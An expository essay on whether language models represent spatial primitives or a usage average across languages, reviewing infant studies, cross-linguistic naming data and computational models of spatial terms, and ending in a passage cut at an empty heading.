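# Whether language models learn spatial primitives or averages of how people talk about space

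## The two hypotheses and why they are hard to separate

Spatial language describes where things are and where they are going, and languages divide it up differently. English speakers use *in* both for putting a cassette in its case and for putting an apple in a bowl. Korean speakers use two verbs, which Choi and Bowerman (1991) describe in *Learning to express motion events in English and Korean*. *Kkita* is used for the cassette, which fits its case tightly, and *nehta* for putting something into a loose container. *Kkita* also covers putting a ring on a finger or a top on a pen, where English speakers use *on*.

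A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next piece of text, usually across many languages. For the cassette and the apple, a model trained on both English and Korean might store a few basic relational notions, such as containment and tightness of fit, which the words of each language combine in their own way. Cognitive scientists call these notions spatial primitives, and some think people are born with them. Alternatively, the model might store a language average, which pools how people talk about space across the training text and weights each language by how much text it supplies. English supplies the most text for most models, so the average would lie close to English.

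To illustrate the difference, suppose that two scenes have a similarity of 1 in a language if its speakers use the same word for both, and 0 if they don't, and that the training text is 90% English and 10% Korean. The average similarity, weighted by each language's share of the text, is then 0.9 for the cassette and the apple, which share a word only in English, and 0.1 for the cassette and the ring, which share a word only in Korean. With equal amounts of text in the two languages, both averages would be 0.5.

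A model with separate components for containment and tight fit would behave differently. It would represent the cassette as having both, the apple as having only containment, and the ring as having only tight fit. English *in* would follow the containment component and Korean *kkita* would follow the fit component, whatever the mix of languages in the text. No real model computes similarities this crudely, but the example illustrates the main prediction, which is that changing the mix of languages shifts an average but not the components.

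### The proposed primitives

Levinson (2003) describes an orthodox view of spatial language in which the simplest spatial notions are proximity, contiguity and containment. On this view, IN, ON and UNDER are primitive concepts or very nearly so (IN, for instance, might reduce to partial inclusion), and prepositions express them more or less directly. Theorists who accept something like this view still disagree about where the notions come from.

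The philosopher Mark Johnson proposed in his 1987 book *The Body in the Mind* that spatial primitives come from having a body. He called them image schemas, recurring patterns of bodily experience that underlie the meanings of words. Evans, in *The perceptual basis of spatial representation*, describes the CONTAINER schema as an interior, a boundary and an exterior, plus some knowledge of what containers do, such as that coffee moves with its cup. The words *in*, *into* and *out* draw on this schema, as do phrases such as *in love* and *in trouble*. Image schemas do not depend on any single sense, and blind people have them too.

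Jean Mandler, a developmental psychologist, proposed that infants form these schemas by attending closely to a scene and recoding a small part of what they perceive into a simpler format, losing much of the detail. This gives them notions such as containment and support before they have any words. In *How to Build a Baby*, Mandler (1992) assumes that the capacity for this analysis is innate, but she does not think the concepts have to be, even though they appear early.

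Every language has closed-class forms, small sets of grammatical words and endings, such as prepositions, that speakers rarely add to. The linguist Leonard Talmy finds a relatively closed inventory of fundamental spatial elements underlying these forms. The elements combine into the schemas that particular words express. In *The fundamental system of spatial schemas in language*, he calls the inventory universally available, meaning that every language can draw on it.

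The firmest claim about innateness comes from work on core knowledge. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core Knowledge*, argue that humans are endowed with a small number of separate systems on which later skills and beliefs build. They see evidence for four, one of which represents inanimate objects and their mechanical interactions. Hespos and Spelke (2004), in *Conceptual precursors to language*, link infants' sensitivity to tight and loose fit to such representations, which other animals share.

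There is no agreed list of primitives. *Understanding spatial relations* (McDonough, Choi and Mandler, 2003) lists the candidates that earlier researchers had suggested: containment, support, contact, opening and closing, horizontality, verticality and path. *Grounding Agent Reasoning in Image Schemas* (Olivier and Bouraoui, 2025) aims to write image schemas in formal logic for use by artificial agents. It relies on a finer classification, in which support is a compound that requires both UP/DOWN and CONTACT, and going into something requires OBJECT, CONTAINER and PATH. If a researcher searches a model and finds no single component for support, that is evidence against the older list but not against the finer classification.

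Critics have also doubted that a short list of primitives could account for spatial words. McDonough and colleagues report the objections that some proposed primitives, such as those that separate *tall* from *wide*, seem too sophisticated for an infant, and that a list covering every distinction in every language would be very long. For example, Choi and Bowerman list separate Korean verbs for putting clothes on the trunk, the head, the feet and the waist or wrist, and a primitive for footwear seems implausible. McDonough and colleagues answer that only the common, early-learned words need to rest on a universal stock of distinctions, which infants might acquire through experience and which different languages could package in different ways. In their experiments, infants of 9 to 14 months already distinguished tight from loose containment.

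This packaging account is the version worth testing on a model. Under it, English *in* is one way of grouping scenes, not a primitive. Korean speakers also make the distinction behind this grouping, as well as a distinction of fit that English prepositions ignore.

The Korean half of the example is in dispute. Kawachi (2007), in *Korean putting verbs do not categorize space contrastively*, denies that *kkita* means tight fit and argues that it describes sliding one object along the inner or outer side of another, with friction between them. Chang, Choi and Ko asked Korean children and adults to describe scenes and found that both groups relied on how particular pairs of objects usually go together, such as rings, which tend to fit tightly on fingers. This reliance grew with age. If they are right, a good part of the meaning of *kkita* is knowledge about rings, fingers, pens and caps, and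 a model could learn that from the nouns that occur near the verb, without an abstract component for fit.

### Frames of reference and spatial operations

An apple is in a bowl wherever the observer stands. Words such as *left* and *front*, however, need a frame of reference, the coordinate system behind a spatial phrase. A relative frame uses the viewer's perspective, as when a ball is to the left of a tree from where the speaker is standing. An intrinsic frame uses the sides of the reference object, so a ball near a car's headlights is in front of the car for every observer. An absolute frame uses fixed bearings, as when the ball is north of the tree.

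Changing the frame of reference and combining relations also require computation. Suppose a cup stands to the left of a plate and the speaker walks round to the opposite side of the table. The cup is now on the speaker's right. In the speaker's coordinates, with the plate at the origin, its position has rotated 180 degrees, from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). To combine relations, we can add displacements. If a fork lies at (−1, 0) from the plate and a glass lies at (0, 1) from the fork, the glass lies at (−1, 1) from the plate.

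Rotating a viewpoint, combining relations and updating a location after a move are spatial operations. Some papers also call them primitives, which is confusing because a model could have primitives without operations, or the reverse. Research on people also separates the two. Evans, for example, explains image schemas as concepts that grow out of perception, and elsewhere in the same chapter discusses the brain's mapping system, which O'Keefe and Nadel placed in the hippocampus. That system relates places to one another regardless of where the animal is.

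Evidence about operations is therefore only weak evidence about relational primitives. Walking round a table changes left and right in the same way for Korean and English speakers, so training on either language rewards the same computation. A model might well use one mechanism for both languages and still handle containment and fit by averaging over usage.

### How researchers look inside a model

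A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. When the input contains *the ring on her finger*, any information the model has computed about the ring's position must be in these vectors. The dispute between primitives and averages is about how the vectors are organised.

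A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To look for tight fit, a researcher would gather activations from many sentences, label each sentence as tight or loose, and fit a weighted sum of the activation values that predicts the label. The researcher would then test the probe on sentences that weren't used to fit it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, explain that the probe has to be simple because a sufficiently complicated function could compute the property itself, so its success would reveal little about the network. Even a simple probe's accuracy means little without controls.

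Probes can only find what a researcher thought to label, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is an auxiliary network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which a researcher interprets by reading the passages that activate it. A feature that responded to English *in* and Korean *nehta*, and to little else, would be a candidate for a shared containment component, though "containment" would still be the researcher's interpretation.

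Neither method shows that the model uses the information it contains. Li and colleagues give the example of a network whose activation has two parts, with the information in one part and all later computation using only the other. A probe would find the information even though it had no effect on the output. To test for such an effect, researchers use causal intervention, which means changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Steering adds a direction to the activation, patching replaces it with an activation from a different text, and ablation removes part of it.

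Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron in the network tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. An equivalent result for space would be finding a direction whose removal made a model confuse *kkita* with *nehta* in Korean without changing its use of *in* and *on* in English.

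### What "innate-like" can mean for a network

An untrained language model does not understand containment, because its weights start as random numbers. Its designers choose three things before training, none of which is defined in terms of space: the architecture, which determines how information can flow between tokens and layers; the initialisation, which is the method for drawing the random starting weights; and the training objective, which for most models is predicting the next token.

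A network's architecture, initialisation and objective could favour some outcomes over others. Mandler's theory similarly holds that infants have an innate capacity for analysis and form concepts by using it. The corresponding claim about networks is that these three factors tend to produce certain spatial components from almost any text about where things are. One could test this by training networks on bodies of text that divide space up in different ways, including ways that no human language uses, with several random starts for each. If the claim is right, the same structure should appear in all of them. The disposition could also be a matter of degree, in which case a network might learn a containment category from fewer examples than an arbitrary one but eventually learn both.

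Johnson's theory gives no reason to expect any of this, because a model trained on text has no bodily experience. Olivier and Bouraoui doubt for related reasons that statistical learning from text can capture the full depth of human concepts. A CONTAINER-like component in a language model would therefore resemble the human schema in structure but have a different origin.

### Four possible outcomes

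An experiment needs to distinguish more possibilities than primitives and averages. A model might handle each language separately, with neither common components nor an average. It might also have inherited structure, meaning common components that come entirely from what human languages already share rather than from the model's own dispositions. The table shows all four outcomes, again using English and Korean.

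| Outcome | What the model contains | If a researcher intervenes on it | If the training text changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common components | A few components, such as containment and tight fit, which each language's words combine differently | Weakening tight fit disturbs the choice between *kkita* and *nehta* and leaves *in* alone | The components remain, even with text that divides space as no human language does; only their links to words change |
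| One language average | A single layout of spatial meanings for all languages, closest to the language with the most text | Both languages shift together along the dominant language's categories, so Korean errors look English | The layout moves towards whichever language gains text |
| Separate mechanisms | One layout for each language, close to its own speakers' usage | A change to the English mechanism has no effect on Korean output | More English text leaves the Korean layout where it was |
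| Inherited structure | The same components as in the first row, learned from what human languages have in common | The same effects as in the first row | The components weaken or disappear when the text lacks the pattern that human languages share |

Both hypotheses could be partly true of a real model. It might have a shared component for containment and a separate Korean mechanism for fit, or shared components for frequent words and an average for rare ones. A result about one spatial relation therefore may not hold for others.

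Researchers can make progress on the average and the separate mechanisms with existing models, by comparing layouts across languages and by intervening in one language and measuring the effect in another. Common components and inherited structure are much harder to tell apart. Their rows describe the same components with the same effects on the output and differ only in the last column, which concerns text that an ordinary model has never had. All of its training text originates with people who have similar bodies, live under the same gravity and put things into cups. If Talmy is right about a universal inventory, or Spelke about core knowledge, the regularities they describe are already in the text of every language. A network with no spatial disposition could learn them from that text, and a probe, a sparse autoencoder or an intervention would then give the same result as for a network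 disposed to form them.

The regularity may even be detectable in text without a neural network. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of many facts about the world. They propose calling a model's internal picture "learned" only if a function as simple as the one that reads it from the model could not also read it from the input. This check is useful for spatial relations because a layout already present in word counts is not evidence that the network contributed anything. Passing the check would not settle which hypothesis is right, though, because a network can need a lot of computation to extract a structure that still comes from regularities in human language.

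Looking at where languages disagree may not separate the two hypotheses. English prepositions do not mark tightness of fit, but a model trained only on English could still learn a tight-fit component from how people talk. Choi and Bowerman mention the English verbs *fit*, *jam* and *stuff*, and a model could build the component from sentences that use them.

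## Containment and support in infants and across languages

To find out which spatial notions people share, psychologists have tested infants who cannot yet speak, and linguists have asked speakers of many languages to describe the same pictures.

### Tight and loose fit before speech

Infants cannot describe what they see, so researchers measure how long they look at it. In a habituation experiment, a researcher shows an infant one kind of event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, then shows a different event. If the infant looks longer again, they have noticed the difference.

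In *Conceptual precursors to language*, Susan Hespos and Elizabeth Spelke tested five-month-olds from an English-speaking environment. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Which comes first, language or thought* (2004), the infants watched cylinders going in and on containers that fitted them tightly or loosely. Once the infants were bored, the researchers changed the fit, and the infants paid attention again. The infants also divided a continuous range of such actions into tight and loose categories, as Korean-speaking adults do but English-speaking adults do not.

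Hespos and Spelke compare this result with how infants learn the sounds of speech. Young infants can hear most of the sound distinctions that any language uses, and over their first year they become less sensitive to those that their own language ignores. Sensitivity to fit may decline in a similar way. *To generalize or not to generalize* (2009) reports that Korean-speaking adults responded to a change in fit but English-speaking adults did not.

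McDonough and colleagues tested infants aged 9 to 14 months with a wider range of objects than cylinders and containers. Each infant first watched films of a single relation, such as tight containment, with objects that differed in shape, size, colour and texture. In one film a book went into a fitted cover, and in another a cork went into a bottle. Two screens then showed new objects side by side. On one, for example, a hand pressed foam letters into letter-shaped holes in a mat, and on the other it put the same letters into bowls.

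An infant who had grasped the common relation should look longer at one screen than the other. McDonough and colleagues counted a preference for either screen as evidence, because infants tend to look at familiar things while they are still working them out and at new things once they have finished. Half of the infants had watched tight containment first and half the contrasting relation, so a general liking for one of the films could not explain the result. Adults did the same task, then watched four demonstrations with real objects and chose the one that did not belong.

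| Contrast | Group | Seconds looking at familiar relation | Seconds looking at new relation | Adults who chose the odd one out correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight containment and loose support | 9-month-olds, English-speaking homes (14) | 3.06 | 2.10 | |
| | 11-month-olds, English-speaking homes (14) | 2.20 | 2.96 | |
| | 14-month-olds, English-speaking homes (14) | 2.06 | 3.49 | |
| | English-speaking adults (32) | 3.39 | 3.66 | 78% |
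| Tight and loose containment | Infants, English-speaking homes (24) | 3.41 | 1.86 | |
| | Infants, Korean-speaking homes (12) | 4.68 | 2.47 | |
| | English-speaking adults (32) | 3.55 | 3.62 | 38% |
| | Korean-speaking adults (20) | 4.51 | 2.29 | 80% |

The result for tight and loose containment matters most because English speakers use *in* for both. Infants from both kinds of home preferred the familiar relation, and so did the Korean-speaking adults. The English-speaking adults had no preference, and they scored 38% on the second task, which was not reliably better than the 25% expected from guessing. They most often explained their wrong choices by pointing to the objects themselves, for example saying that one was made of a different material. None of the Korean speakers gave that kind of reason.

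The infant results are less secure than the adult ones. In the first experiment, only the 14-month-olds had a statistically reliable preference. The Korean group had four infants at each of three ages, and half of them hardly looked at the new relation in the second test, so the figures in the table come from the first test alone. McDonough and colleagues found no significant difference in preference between the two groups of infants, but with so few Korean infants they could easily have missed a moderate one.

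English-speaking adults can still perceive fit. Seven of the 32 explained their choice by saying that some objects fitted tightly or loosely, and one remarked that the loose objects rattled around. McDonough and colleagues conclude that the distinction between tight and loose fit becomes less salient to people whose language does not regularly mark it. The adults may also have named the actions silently as they watched, in which case the task partly measures vocabulary.

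### Children's first spatial words

If all infants start with the same few concepts, they might attach their first spatial words to those concepts and adjust the meanings later. A Korean child would then start by using *kkita* for containment in general and have to unlearn this. Some evidence supports a common starting point. Johnston and Slobin found in 1979 that children learning English, Turkish, Hungarian and Serbo-Croatian acquired words for *in*, *on*, *under* and *beside* before words for *between*, *in front of* and *behind*.

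However, Choi and Bowerman found that, in spontaneous speech, children used spatial words with the meanings of their own language from as early as 17 to 20 months. English learners soon used *up*, *down* and *in* both when they moved themselves and when they moved an object. Korean learners used separate words for the two cases, as Korean adults do. English learners also extended *up* and *down* to changes of posture, such as sitting down, for which Korean children used different verbs.

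English-speaking and Korean-speaking children grouped containment and fit differently. English-speaking children said *in* for a peg going tightly into a hole and for a toy going into a basket. Korean children said *kkita* for a piece going into a puzzle and also for joining two Lego bricks, where nothing is contained.

Spontaneous speech is hard to compare because children talk about different things. In *Early Sensitivity to Language-Specific Spatial Categories in English and Korean*, Choi, McDonough and colleagues (1999) therefore tested what children understood. They showed pairs of films to 20 English learners and 10 Korean learners aged 18 to 23 months, with and without a sentence containing *in* or *kkita*. In one pair, one film showed a ring dropping into a large basket and the other showed a ring going tightly onto a pole. When they heard the word, English learners looked towards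 the basket and Korean learners towards the pole. When one of the films showed a book going into a fitted cover, which both words describe, the two groups looked at the same film.

Children learning languages other than Korean also pick up their language's spatial categories early. Children under two who were learning Tzotzil, a Mayan language, already used the verb *xoj* skilfully. It covers actions that leave a long object with a ring or tube around it, so it applies to putting a ring on a pole and to putting an arm into a sleeve. When Bowerman and Choi asked children aged two to three and a half to describe a standard set of actions, even the youngest grouped the actions more like adults who spoke their language than like children their age who spoke another.

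These findings rule out a simple version of the primitives hypothesis, in which each early word stands for one universal concept. They leave open the packaging account, in which infants start with more distinctions than any one language marks and learn which ones to combine. Bowerman and Choi went further and concluded that learning a language in some sense teaches children how to conceptualise space. The infant results count against their conclusion in the case of fit, because infants respond to fit before they know a word for it.

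Children who use words differently may still see events in much the same way. *Rethinking the Origins of Cross‐Language Effects* compares children who speak Japanese, which has several verbs for putting things into containers, with children who speak English, which has one general category. English has more verbs than Japanese for closing garments. The differences between the two groups were minimal for both kinds of action. Children's early speech is therefore good evidence of what their words mean, but weaker evidence of how they perceive space.

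### Naming the same pictures

Most researchers who compare how adults describe space in different languages show them the same drawings, the Topological Relations Picture Series (TRPS), which Melissa Bowerman and Eric Pederson created in 1992. Each of the 71 drawings shows one object in relation to another, such as a cup on a table, a fish in a bowl, a ring on a finger or a stamp on a letter. A researcher asks where the first object is and records the spatial term in the answer. Drawings that receive the same term form a category in that language, and researchers can compare these categories across languages.

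In 2003, Stephen Levinson and Sérgio Meira used the series of drawings to test whether spatial terms express universal concepts in nine unrelated languages. If every language had one term for containment and another for support, the same drawings should have shared a term in all nine. They found no category common to all the languages, but certain groups of drawings tended to share a term across languages, so the categories were not arbitrary. Speakers of different languages drew the boundaries around these clusters in different places and divided them more or less finely. Several research groups have since built computational models to explain why the clusters recur.

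In Choi and colleagues' examples, speakers of Tzeltal, another Mayan language, have no single word like *in*. They use different terms for things in a container that is wider than it is tall, in one that is taller than it is wide, and in liquid. Dutch speakers divide much of what English speakers call *on* between *op*, for something that rests comfortably on a surface, like a cup on a table, and *aan*, for something that has to be held in place, like a picture on a wall or an apple on a twig.

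The psychologist Barbara Landau's distinction between core and non-core cases helps describe this pattern. In core containment, an object is inside a container, like an apple in a bowl. In core support, one object rests on top of another, which holds it up. Non-core cases depend on some other mechanism, such as hanging, sticking or embedding. English speakers can say *on* for all kinds of support, but they often use a more specific verb for the non-core ones, as in *the coat is hanging on the hook*. To study the distinction in more detail, Landau and her colleagues developed 44 further scenes covering six subtypes of containment and five of support.

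Languages agree more about core cases than non-core ones, but they need not divide cases where Landau separates core from non-core. Dutch speakers use *op* for a cup on a table, which is core support, and also for a sticker on a cupboard and a fly on a ceiling, which are not. Even the core cases are not universal categories, since Tzeltal speakers use different words for apples in bowls and pencils in jars, depending on the shape of the container. Non-core cases are more informative for testing a model. Treating a cup on a table as support is consistent with almost any account of what a model has learned, but its treatment of the sticker and a picture on a wall could show whether it follows English or Dutch usage.

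The clusters also depend on which pictures the speakers saw. Li, Carstensen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets*, point out that Bowerman and Pederson chose the drawings to explore how far *in* and *on* can stretch, not to cover all spatial relations. Only a few of the drawings, such as a boy behind a chair, call for terms like *behind* and *left of*, and researchers study frames of reference with separate experiments. Colour researchers can sample evenly from a standard colour space, but spatial relations have no equivalent. A cluster of containment scenes found with these drawings might therefore not appear with a different set.

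When a data set has only one speaker per language, a researcher cannot tell whether an unusual answer reflects the language or the person. One data set that Li and colleagues use has at least 13 speakers for each of seven languages, but another covers 21 languages with a single speaker each. The only French speaker in the second set described the stamp as being at the top right of the letter, though *sur* ("on") would have been enough.

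### From looking times to innate primitives

The infant experiments are the main evidence that the shared tendencies come before language. Some researchers go further and infer that containment, support and fit are innate concepts. That inference is open to doubt because looking times may not measure concepts, and five months may be long enough for an infant to learn them.

An infant who looks longer at a loose fit after many tight ones has detected some difference between them. The difference might be fit in general or something more specific, such as a visible gap around the cylinder. Evans distinguishes percepts, which are tied to what a person is sensing at the time, from concepts, which generalise over many experiences and which a person can recall when nothing is there to see. Infants in a looking experiment respond to a scene in front of them, so their behaviour could depend on percepts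 alone.

Researchers can narrow this gap by changing the objects between the first films and the test, as McDonough and colleagues did. In *Six-Month-Old Infants’ Categorization of Containment Spatial Relations*, Casasola, Cohen and Chiarello (2003) habituated infants to four pairs of objects in a containment relation, then showed them a new example of containment and an example of a different relation. The infants looked longer at the different relation, which suggests that they had generalised across objects. A single visible detail cannot easily explain this result, but the result does not show that an infant can think about containment when no container is present.

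Older infants also fail some tests that they should pass if they have general concepts. At 10 and 18 months, infants from English-speaking homes struggled to form a category of tight fit that included both containment and support, at least when they watched complex objects on video. At 14 and 18 months, infants had trouble forming an abstract category of support. These tests may have been harder than the one with cylinders, or the children may have begun by 18 months to group things as English speakers do. Either way, success at five months does not mean that an infant has a concept that works for all objects.

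The second weak point is that five-month-olds could already have learned about fit from seeing people put spoons in cups, cups on tables and lids on jars. Most of this learning would have to come from watching. *Getting Some Space* reports that even eight-month-olds put few pieces of a nesting toy in or on one another, whereas 13-month-olds did both, and that caregivers built such arrangements in front of the infants.

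Infants' understanding of support also develops in stages. In Renée Baillargeon's experiments, infants first distinguish supported objects from unsupported ones, and only later consider how much an object must overlap its support. Learning would produce this sequence, but so could the maturing of an innate capacity. The experiment with five-month-olds shows that infants can notice fit without knowing Korean verbs, but it cannot rule out that they need experience with objects.

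Nativists have a reply to each point. First, habituation is not necessary to get results, although some critics had argued that infants in these experiments respond only to what the earlier trials made familiar or new. Four-month-olds who saw only the test events still looked longer when a wide object disappeared completely inside a narrow container, so they seem to have already had an expectation about width.

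The reply to the argument about learning is that infants' sensitivity to fit belongs to a more general system for representing objects. If a cylinder fits tightly in a container, pulling on the cylinder may bring the container with it, whereas a loose cylinder comes out alone, so noticing fit helps predict how objects will move. Other animals share this system, so human language cannot be its source. *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup* adds evidence from adults, whose visual system also seems to favour some of the distinctions that infants notice, including the one between containment and one object hiding another.

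This reply is persuasive about language but less so about innateness. Other animals also have experience with objects, and adults have decades of it, so neither comparison rules out learning. A more direct test would be to raise animals that never see one object go inside another and check whether they still notice the difference between a tight and a loose fit.

The reply also changes what is supposed to be innate. *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke's later summary of core knowledge, discusses separate systems for objects, places and number, among others, but none for containment. Infants might have an innate ability to track objects and use it to work out containment and fit. This is close to Mandler's view that infants form spatial concepts by analysing what they see, and it would make containment early and widespread without making it a primitive in the strict sense.

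The human evidence is therefore stronger for shared tendencies than for innate concepts. Infants notice containment and fit before they speak, and speakers of unrelated languages tend to group some of the same scenes together. But children learn their own language's categories before age two, and adults disagree about many scenes beyond the core cases. Both the tendencies and the disagreements affect which words people choose, so the text that language models learn from reflects both.

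## Computational models of how languages divide up space

Unrelated languages often group some of the same spatial scenes under one word. Their speakers might share a set of spatial primitives, which each language combines in its own way. Alternatively, people everywhere might find the same scenes similar, and languages might group similar scenes because this makes communication efficient. Researchers have built both explanations into computational models and compared the results with real languages.

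### A network with spatial detectors built in

*The Human Semantic Potential* (Regier, 1996) describes a neural network that learns which spatial terms describe simple films. Each film shows one two-dimensional object moving or staying still relative to another. Regier trained the network on terms from English, German, Russian, Japanese and Mixtec, an indigenous language of Mexico.

The network does not have to discover everything from the films. Regier designed some of its nodes to detect particular spatial features and left training to determine what the others represent. Suppose a ball rolls into a box and out of the other side. The network processes the film roughly as follows:

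1. In each frame, orientation nodes measure angles, such as the angle between a vertical line and the line joining the centres of the ball and the box. This angle helps to distinguish *above* from *left*.
2. Other nodes compare the areas that the two objects occupy. They detect whether the objects touch and whether the ball is inside the box.
3. A third group of nodes records the highest, lowest and average values that other nodes reach during the film. The ball is inside the box at some point but not at the end, which distinguishes *through* from *into*.
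4. The trained nodes combine this information, and the output nodes indicate which spatial terms apply.

Learners hear which words fit a scene, but adults rarely tell them which words do not. Learners also cannot assume that an unused word is wrong. An object above a box is also outside it, so a speaker who says *above* has not ruled out *outside*. Regier therefore treated the absence of a word as weak evidence that the word did not fit. When he gave this evidence no weight, the network labelled every position as outside the box. When he gave it too much, the network recognised only some of the positions that were outside. An intermediate weight produced the right category.

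Regier also used the network to predict which systems of spatial terms are possible. He predicted that no language has two closed-class words for events that differ only in the order of what happens along the way. For example, one ball might pass above a box, then below it, before landing to one side, while a second ball passes below the box first. The highest, lowest and average values are the same for both events, so the network gives the same output for both. He also predicted that a language with a word for *through* or *out of* must have a word for *in*.

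Tabor, in a 1997 review of *The Human Semantic Potential*, objects that these predictions follow trivially from the features Regier built in, and so reveal little about what is easy or hard for a network to learn. Tabor adds that learning could even violate the second prediction. A node's random starting weights might make it respond most strongly when one object is inside another. The network could then learn a word for *through* from a language that had no word for *in*. Such a start is very unlikely, so Tabor suggests that the constraints a network itself places on language are probabilistic.

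This objection also applies to arguments about language models. Regier's network shows that a learner with detectors for contact, inclusion and orientation can acquire the spatial terms of several languages, but it doesn't show that the detectors are necessary. A language model has no such detectors, so we can infer little from the network's success about what the model would learn from text.

### Composing words from nineteen primitives

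Regier chose the features, and the network learned how to use them. Xu and Kemp (2010), in *Constructing Spatial Concepts from Universal Primitives*, tested more directly whether a fixed list of primitives can define the spatial words of many languages. They collected 19 candidates from earlier research, including containment, support, contact, attachment, hanging, above and below. Three English speakers then decided by majority vote which primitives applied to each of the 71 TRPS drawings.

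Xu and Kemp combined published data on four languages with new data from one speaker of each of 21 others. They then searched for the definition of each word that best matched the drawings it described. A definition is a single primitive in the simplest model but can require several in the conjunction model. If *on* requires both support and contact, it applies to a cup on a table but not to a lamp hanging over the table, because the lamp doesn't touch the table.

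Each drawing has a list of ones and zeros, *s*, showing which primitives are present. Each word has a similar list, *t*, showing which primitives it requires. The word applies when *s* · *t* = |*t*|, where *s* · *t* counts the required primitives that are present and |*t*| counts all those required. Some versions of the model also allow negated primitives. For example, a definition of Mandarin *qian mian*, roughly "in front of", fits the data better if it includes "no contact", because speakers do not use the term for a stamp on a letter.

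Xu and Kemp compared each model's predictions with the speakers' choices using an F-score. This is twice the number of times the model correctly predicts that a word applies, divided by the total of all its predictions that the word applies plus the number of times the word really applies. If a word applies to 10 drawings and its definition picks out 8, 6 of them correctly, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. A perfect definition scores 1. They repeated the analysis with older data that Michele Feist had collected on 27 of the drawings in 16 languages, and with scrambled versions of both data sets.

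| How a word's meaning is built | 25 languages: real data | 25 languages: scrambled data | Feist's 16 languages: real data | Feist's 16 languages: scrambled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One primitive | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| One primitive, possibly negated | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Several primitives together | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Several primitives, some possibly negated | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
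| Weighted sum of primitives | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Every model did better on the real data than on the scrambled data, so the primitives capture something about how these languages group scenes. The benefit of combining them is less clear from the scores alone, because a more flexible definition fits almost any data better. In the 25 languages, the score rises by 0.18 from the first row to the fourth on both real and scrambled data. Xu and Kemp therefore tested whether each improvement was larger on real data than on three kinds of scrambled data. Allowing negation within combinations helped in all six tests across the two data sets. Plain combinations beat single primitives in four of the six, and weighting the primitives didn't help further unless the weights were less restricted.

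These results support the packaging account, in which languages build different words from common distinctions, but they do not show that people or languages use these particular primitives. Xu and Kemp chose the list of primitives in advance, and English speakers judged where each one applied. Thirteen of the 21 languages that Xu and Kemp added are Indo-European, so their words may be similar partly because the languages share an ancestor. Korean is not among the 21, and the list has no primitive for tight fit, so the study did not test the example that has caused the most trouble for simple lists.

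Xu and Kemp expect similarity between scenes to explain nothing further once the primitives are known. They think a cup on a table resembles a stamp on a letter because both involve support and contact. Earlier researchers treated spatial words as regions in a space where similar scenes lie close together, and researchers who study efficient communication start from similarity itself.

### Efficient communication

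The more spatial words a language has, the more precisely its speakers can describe a scene, but the harder the language is to learn. *Simplicity and Informativeness in Semantic Category Systems* describes evidence that languages strike different balances between precision and ease of learning, each close to the best available.

In *Spatial terms reflect near-optimal spatial categories*, Khetarpal, Majid and Regier (2009) found that the spatial terms of nine diverse languages group scenes by similarity in a nearly optimal way, as colour terms do with colours. In *Spatial terms across languages support near-optimal communication*, Khetarpal, Neveu and colleagues (2013) added two languages to the nine, English and Maijɨki, a little-documented language of the Peruvian Amazon. Using more thorough tests, they again found that the categories were close to the most informative possible.

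Researchers in this field often measure similarity by asking people to sort pictures into piles. The similarity of two scenes is the proportion of people who put them in the same pile. *A computational investigation of the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis* (Tseng, Carstensen and colleagues, 2016) compared how speakers of Dutch, English, Chichewa, Mandarin and Maijɨki sorted the TRPS drawings. The results for each pair of languages were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.98, although the languages name the drawings quite differently.

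Language still had a small effect. Tseng and colleagues first predicted each person's piles from the average sorting across all five languages. They then tried to predict where the person had put the drawings that this method misplaced, using how speakers of the person's own language named the scenes. This worked better than chance for most people, including 21 of 24 Dutch speakers and 30 of 38 Chichewa speakers. The effect was larger in languages that make finer distinctions. People therefore seem to share a sense of which spatial scenes are alike, and their language adjusts it slightly. However, the Maijɨki speakers took the test in Spanish, and the researchers recruited the Mandarin speakers on a Californian campus, so neither group was isolated from other languages.

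### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a precise version of the trade-off between simplicity and informativeness. Taroni, Moncla and Laforest (2026), in *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective*, write it as

F<sub>β</sub>[q] = I<sub>q</sub>(M;W) − β I<sub>q</sub>(W;U)

A language does well if this quantity is low. The symbols have the following meanings:

- **U** is the state of the world that the speaker describes, such as a particular arrangement of a cup and a table.
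- **M** is the speaker's mental representation of it, which can leave some doubt about the exact state.
- **W** is the word that the speaker chooses.
- **q** is the encoder, the rule that gives the probability of each word for each meaning. It amounts to the language's system of spatial words.
- **I** is mutual information, measured in bits. It is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. I(M;W) is the complexity of the system, and I(W;U) is its accuracy, or how much the word tells a listener about the world.
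- **β** sets how much accuracy is worth relative to complexity.

Suppose four scenes are equally common: a cup on a table, a stamp on a letter, an apple in a bowl and a fish in a tank. Suppose people's mental representations do not distinguish the cup from the stamp, or the apple from the fish. This is cruder than real similarity, but it simplifies the arithmetic. With β set to 2, four possible languages compare as follows.

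| Words in the language | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | F at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One for cup and stamp, one for apple and fish | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| One for cup and apple, one for stamp and fish | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A separate word for each scene | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The best language has categories like English *on* and *in*, even though the calculation uses only information about which scenes people tend to confuse, with no explicit information about support or containment. For each value of β, the systems with the lowest possible F are on the optimal frontier. Languages can differ and still be efficient because they can be at different points along this frontier.

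### Prepositions in translation

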